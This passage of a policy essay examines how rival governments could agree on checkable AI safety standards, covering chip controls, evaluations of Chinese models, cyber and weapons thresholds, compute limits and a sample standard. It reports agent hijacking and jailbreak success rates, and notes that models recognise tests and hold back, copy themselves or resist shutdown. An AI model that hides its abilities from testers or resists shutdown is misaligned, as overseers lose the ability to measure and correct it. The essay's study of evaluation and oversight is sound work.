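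The political loss, v, can differ between the two states. Suppose the standard also covers false information, and v is 3 for the United States but −1 for China because the standard helps China enforce its existing rules. China would comply if the chance of detection were at least 50%, while the United States would not comply even if detection were certain. Limiting the standard to pathogens would bring v close to 0 for both.

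### Competition, chips and secrecy

The formula treats 3 units of political loss exactly like 3 units of lost sales or military advantage. It can't show which loss is larger in practice, which has to be determined from evidence about what governments do.

Competition gives developers and governments reasons not to comply. A developer that delays a release for testing may lose customers, and its government may fear losing a military lead. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma, in which states may want to limit costly military competition without giving up the civilian uses of the same technology. Doing both is particularly hard with AI models that find software flaws.

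Chip controls are the clearest sign of the rivalry. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the controls are explicitly meant to protect an American advantage and have affected cooperation on AI. A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026).

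Whether the new rule applies depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, so a Chinese company that stopped censoring its models would presumably still be covered. This suggests that Washington's main concern here is Chinese power, not the political content of Chinese models.

The controls also make safety proposals look suspicious. Beijing may think that Washington wants safety rules to keep China behind, while Washington may see a Chinese proposal to slow frontier development as a way to catch up. Such suspicions are reasonable. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) explains that states negotiate for disarmament, stability and advantage, often pursuing several of these at once, and shows that the Nixon administration did so in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A proposal can therefore favour the government that makes it and still reduce the danger to both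 sides.

Secrecy is a separate obstacle. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main difficulty is monitoring a state closely enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because inspectors might expose defence and commercial secrets. AI developers have the same concern, since an inspector who can confirm that a safety test took place might also learn how the model works.

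The fear that governments will use safety language to justify censorship is more directly about values. A government can support a safeguard against AI-assisted attacks but reject the text because it distrusts how another government will interpret it, as happened with the spam clause in Dubai. Precise wording would help, but it would not remove that distrust.

### Disagreements between the United States and Europe

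If differing values were the main obstacle, the United States and Europe should find agreement much easier than the United States and China do. In some ways they do. For example, American and British government institutes have tested models together. But the United States stayed out of the Paris Call and has no federal equivalent of the EU's binding duties for frontier developers.

The two sides also disagree about values. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues point to significant differences in how people understand privacy and in privacy law. The EU's highest court struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. The governments negotiated a new arrangement each time because so much trade depended on the transfers.

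A conflict over values can interrupt cooperation without ending it if both sides have enough to gain. Similar values don't guarantee common AI rules, since governments can still disagree about how much the rules would burden their companies.

The United States and most of Europe are military allies as well as democracies, so it is hard to tell from this comparison whether alliance or democracy makes joint testing possible. Values may also affect which countries a government fears. Yet the Soviet Union and China were both communist states when their troops fought on their border in 1969, so a shared ideology doesn't guarantee trust.

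On this evidence, competition and the difficulty of confirming compliance are probably bigger obstacles than differing values to a narrow standard on pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control. Values could easily become the main obstacle to a standard that also covers manipulation or false information.

### Which safety research can rivals share?

Rivals can sometimes share a safety technique without sharing the technology it protects. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked.

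AI safety research is harder to separate from the technology. Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in working with a rival:

- The research makes AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It helps the rival catch up or move ahead.
- It exposes secrets about other sensitive technology or infrastructure.
- It gives the rival a chance to cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

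They then assess four areas of research. The table gives an example and a leading concern for each.

| Area | Example | Leading concern | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Revealing hardware secrets, or hidden backdoors | Better |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States steering the rules to their own advantage | Better |
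| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | Misuse to build more capable models, or tampering | Worse |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of dangerous abilities | Revealing how to get the most out of a model | Worse |

Verification mostly confirms claims about a system and need not reveal new abilities. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Tests can be more sensitive to share because they may use techniques that bring out a model's full ability. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and this kind of reasoning was later built into some models.

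These are judgements rather than measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues come from Western institutions, so Chinese officials might rank the dangers differently. The paper also assesses the risks of cooperation without comparing the benefits, and the areas that are easiest to share are not always the most useful. A shared standard, for example, would need tests of whether AI systems help with weapons and cyberattacks, which are among the most sensitive subjects.

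Countries could partly avoid this problem by keeping sensitive tests at home and working together on what makes any test reliable. For example, they could study how to tell whether a model has seen the questions in training. Bucknall and colleagues consider such basic research less likely to leak secrets.

The suggestion of a common definition of an AI incident is more immediately useful. The US–China incident channel still lacks one, and the two governments could write one without showing each other their models.

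## Can safety be checked without judging political content?

Checking whether a rival keeps a safety promise involves running a test, reading a report or counting chips. Most of this work needs no political judgement because the results are technical, such as whether a model breaks into a test network. Politics mainly affects which questions are asked.

A checkable standard would probably have five parts:

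| Part | What testers measure | Who does it | What they disclose | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Whether a model can carry out an attack, or helps people plan one | Developer, then a government institute | Scores, method and computing budget, but no dangerous content | The model recognises the test and holds back |
| Safeguards | How often the model helps with dangerous requests, including disguised ones | The same, plus hired attackers | Success rate of each type of attack | Someone finds a new method later |
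| Security of weights | Whether intruders or staff can copy the model | Outside security testers | The kind of attacker it withstood, but not the defences | A state has more time and skill than the testers |
| Incident reports | What happened, and how fast the developer reported it | Developer, then its government | Systems affected and how to recognise the problem | Nobody notices, or the developer keeps quiet |
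| Limits on computing power | Operations used in training | Inspectors who track chips | Location and use of large clusters | Better methods need fewer operations |

Security checks and computing limits don't depend on a model's answers, but safeguard tests do. The requests used in those tests should therefore come from an agreed list of weapons and cyberattack tasks that leaves out "extremism" and "false information".

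### American tests of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 sets of tasks. The evaluation covered both security and political content.

In the security tests, agents worked in a simulated environment containing malicious instructions. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

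These large gaps matter to anyone who uses the models, including Chinese companies. But CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from their weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The official service, with its filters, might have refused more requests.

The political test counted how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives when asked sensitive questions. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. That ratio doesn't show how common the behavior was, since it could mean 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%. In December 2025 CAISI gave rates for another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had expanded the set of questions by then, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

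The political measure counts only one government's narratives, so a model that repeated misleading American ones would still get a good score. A wider measure would still need a standpoint. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), from the testing company Vals AI, states its standpoint openly. It counts an answer as leaning towards China if, among other things, the answer describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". That definition is reasonable for Western customers, but China would not accept it in a shared standard.

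The presentation mixed safety and politics further. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese official could easily dismiss the hijacking result as part of a sales campaign, even though it is useful to both countries.

Developers around the world build products on Chinese models and might unknowingly pass on their political line, which is a security argument for testing narratives. The evidence is mixed. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that models trained on a Chinese model's answers don't always keep its censorship. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, describes tests in which developers struggled to remove such censorship. A government can investigate this risk for its own users without making the result part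 of an international standard.

CAISI's later evaluations suggest that the two subjects are easy to separate:

| Published | Model | Main safety or capability result | Political narratives tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Far easier to hijack and jailbreak than American models | Yes |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Yes |
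| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the American frontier | No |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mixed safeguards | No |
| July 2026, with Britain | Kimi K3 | Well below the best models at cyberattacks | No |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much evaluators can learn about a model's safety without asking it political questions. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit, a way to attack through a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. The comparison favours the American models somewhat, because CAISI tested their safeguards with the companies' filters on and ran GLM-5.2 from its weights.

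AI developers and outside evaluators can disagree even when the tests leave out politics. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which is good practice, but two of the nine were not public, so DeepSeek can't fully check the finding.

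The centre's mandate is also awkward for a neutral tester. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it under its new name on the page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which lists tests for cyber and weapons risks alongside tests for "malign foreign influence". Another of the centre's tasks is to help ensure American dominance of international standards.

### Tests that several countries run together

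Joint tests make it harder for one government to choose all the questions. Singapore's AI safety institute led one with partners that included Japan, Kenya, France, South Korea and Britain. They tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, with no category for political opinion.

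The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The institutes also compared the AI judge that scored the answers with human reviewers, and found that its reliability varied in the same way. A model that passes in English may therefore fail in Telugu, and an automatic score may not reveal the failure. A shared standard should require testing in each member's languages and have native speakers check a sample of the results. It should also cover a narrower category than "crime", since countries punish different things.

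The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 was narrower. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes two tasks. One asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. The other, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not prevent these attempts.

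A tester in Beijing could run the same kind of test and record the same steps, whatever either government thinks of Kimi's politics. But the simulation has no active defenders, so finishing it doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

China has not joined these tests, and its own work has a different focus. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and invented answers. Chinese developers also publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis found them for only 31 of 857 model releases, and for only nine at or before launch, according to *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), an article in China Economic Review. In the United States, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to testing before release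 (*Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, CDO Magazine, 2026).

### A common threshold

A test is of little use unless countries agree on which results require action. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., July 2026) proposed minimum thresholds that any developer could make stricter, starting from the policies of three companies. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold depended on expected harm, OpenAI's depended on what a model can do, and Anthropic had no threshold.

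In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and the company classified the model as high-risk and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but that result triggered nothing under Anthropic's formal policy.

To compare such policies, Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm that a model adds in a year. For each type of attack:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

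One way to estimate the harm an AI model adds is to subtract the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it for each type of attack, add up the differences, and multiply the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public service, less for a service restricted to vetted customers, and possibly more than 1 for open weights.

The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Under its assumptions, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. Reducing that added cost to below $1 billion, a benchmark taken from California's law, would require restrictions that cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level (1 ÷ 68).

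These numbers are uncertain. The baseline could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the release factors are guesses, and the calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders. California's figure also applies to a single incident, not to a year of small frauds. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge all this and propose a simpler threshold, under which an AI model needs extra safeguards once it can complete The Last Ones at all, given 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and a fixed software set-up.

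The threshold requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter. But with the exact method chosen for calculating the interval, one success is always enough. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.3%, so Kimi K3 would cross the threshold if its test used the required set-up.

The opposite error, missing something the model can do, is more worrying. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of failing ten attempts in a row. With 59 attempts, the chance that it fails them all drops below 5%. More attempts don't help if the model deliberately holds back. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them, and American models have shown the same awareness.

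Anterola and colleagues could not set a threshold for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages and multiply the probabilities of success at each stage, adjusting for alternative routes. Existing tests mostly measure the stages where information is the obstacle, and there is too little evidence on the physical stages. For AI that automates AI research, they propose measuring the usual rate of progress and acting when a model clearly exceeds it.

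The proposal describes the cyber threshold as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable", because no regulator can punish a developer for missing a common minimum. It also does not examine any Chinese developer's policy, so it is a better basis for an agreement between American companies than for one between countries.

### Secret tests for weapons knowledge

Weapons tests are harder to share than a simulated network, because publishing the questions and good answers could help an attacker, and developers could train their models on them. CAISI therefore keeps its biology questions private, so other governments have to take its results on trust. It also scores only whether a model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answer is correct.

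Governments can publish a test's method without its content. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) specifies in advance who takes part, what kind of attack counts and how large an improvement matters. In this study for Amazon, people with a little scientific training wrote attack plans, some with a model's help and others with only an ordinary search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model's help.

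The model sometimes gave instructions that experts rated equal to a specialist's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement only in plans for radiological weapons. A test that grades only a model's answers could therefore overstate the danger. These studies are politically neutral but slow, and governments could still disagree about who counts as a novice. NIST has published draft guidance on such studies and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

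Two governments could reduce the need for trust by writing separate secret tests to the same specification. Each would run its test at home on the same ten open-weight models and share only the scores. If both tests ranked the models in nearly the same order, each side would have some reason to believe the other's later results. Each could also publish a digital fingerprint of its test file beforehand to prove that it didn't change the questions afterwards, though this wouldn't show that the questions were good.

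Closed models are harder to test because the developer would have to run a foreign test on its own systems or give foreign testers access to its model. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for analysing data without seeing it. Such tools might eventually allow testing without the tester revealing the test or the developer revealing the model.

### Weights and incidents

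Outside testers can check the security of a model's weights by trying to steal them and reporting what level of attacker the defences withstood. This is pointless if the developer publishes the weights, so the check has to come before publication. Z.ai did something similar in August 2026, when it released the weights of GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

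Incident reports are neutral if they describe events and not opinions. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal reports to an authority about particular incidents from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge. A shared standard could require the reports and leave the exchange voluntary, because the exchange would expose more secrets. Outsiders can't see near misses inside a laboratory, although they can sometimes see a break-in.

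### Perplexity as a yardstick

Tests for particular dangers can miss new ones, which is a reason to limit general ability as well. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposes a way to measure general ability. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use the measure for shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Suppose the text has N tokens and the model gave probability p_i to the token that actually came next at each point. Then:

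- Loss: L = −(1/N) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N)
- Perplexity: e^L

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI measures perplexity on its internal code, and GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). That is a perplexity of about 2.7. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

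The measure has an advantage for countries that disagree about values. Developers take it before post-training, so teaching a model to refuse political questions afterwards doesn't change the score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several. The measure also reflects improvements in efficiency, which a count of computing operations does not.

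Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December, and The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) summarises the objections. Each company uses its own code, so the scores aren't comparable. A limit would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for successful answers, and Kaplan warns that this may be more dangerous. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

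Using a common test text would address the first objection but not the second, because perplexity can't reflect what a model learns later. Perplexity might therefore serve as an early warning, but not as the only limit.

Choosing the common text would be difficult. In a hypothetical example, a model predicts an English passage and its Chinese translation equally well, with a total loss of 500 for each.

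| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,000 letters and spaces, 250 tokens | 300 characters, 300 tokens |
| Loss per token | 500 ÷ 250 = 2.00 | 500 ÷ 300 = 1.67 |
| Size in the usual encoding | 1,000 bytes | 900 bytes |
| Loss per byte | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 0.50 | 500 ÷ 900 = 0.56 |

The model looks better in Chinese by one measure and better in English by the other. The subject of the text also affects the result. A model trained on censored data would predict a banned account of the Tiananmen massacre badly, so it would seem less capable than it is. Under a limit on capability, seeming less capable would be an advantage, so each government would want its own models tested on a text they predict badly.

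Computer code is the best compromise because programming languages are the same everywhere, although programmers mostly write names and comments in English. A rival can't check secret code, and published code soon enters training data. Developers could instead use code that programmers in several countries wrote after the models' training ended. That code wouldn't be perfectly neutral, but it would be good enough to show a sudden jump between one developer's successive models.

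### Counting chips

A limit on computing power avoids the choice of text altogether. The most detailed proposal is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to enforce these limits:

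- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site.

Because the two governments don't trust each other, each could also use its own intelligence agencies. Members would trace existing chips through sales records, power use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices.

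A rough calculation shows why the limit on chips is so low. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 chips perform 8 × 10^15. Reaching 10^22 operations would take them about two weeks, and reaching 10^24 would take four years. Someone with 16 secret chips could do modest training, but anything larger would be very slow.

A count of training operations doesn't depend on a model's output, and unlike perplexity, it includes reinforcement learning. But better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, so Scher and colleagues would also ban some AI research. That ban is less neutral than the count because officials would have to decide which ideas are dangerous, and a government that already censors scientists could abuse the power.

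The rules would also prohibit training a model like DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up America's lead and could leak sensitive information, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. Their chip-tracking methods could still support a much milder limit.

### A sample standard

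The following text, which no government has proposed, omits the more ambitious limits and requires nothing that depends on a model's political answers. "Partly" means that outsiders could check some cases, or all of them with the developer's help.

| Clause | Checkable in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| 1. **Scope.** The standard covers help with biological and chemical weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control. It does not cover opinions or accounts of history, politics or religion. | Yes, from the text of each test specification |
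| 2. **Cyber test.** Before release, the developer runs each frontier model at least 59 times on an agreed simulated network, with 100 million tokens per run. One complete attack triggers clauses 4 and 5. | Yes for open-weight models; closed ones need the developer's cooperation |
| 3. **Weapons test.** Each member's institute uses its own secret questions, written to a common specification. It publishes the score and a fingerprint of the test file. A score above an agreed level triggers clauses 4 and 5. | Partly; no common specification or level exists |
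| 4. **Safeguards.** Testers try to defeat the model's refusals in every member's main language, and native speakers check a sample of answers. | Partly; the method exists, but access to closed models is voluntary |
| 5. **Weights.** Outside testers try to steal the weights. The developer does not publish them until two members' institutes have tested a copy retrained for misuse. | Partly; publication is visible, but theft may not be |
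| 6. **Incidents.** Within 72 hours, the developer tells its government if a model enters an outside system without permission, copies itself without permission or resists a shutdown. The government alerts any member at risk. | Partly; outsiders may detect an attack but not a near miss |
| 7. **Computing power.** Developers declare every training run above 10^25 operations and where it took place. | No; nobody can yet confirm from outside that a declaration is complete |
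| 8. **Early warning.** Developers report each new model's loss on the same recently written code. | No; there is no agreed text |
| 9. **Separation.** Members publish any test of political content separately, and a poor result is not a breach. | Yes, from what members publish |
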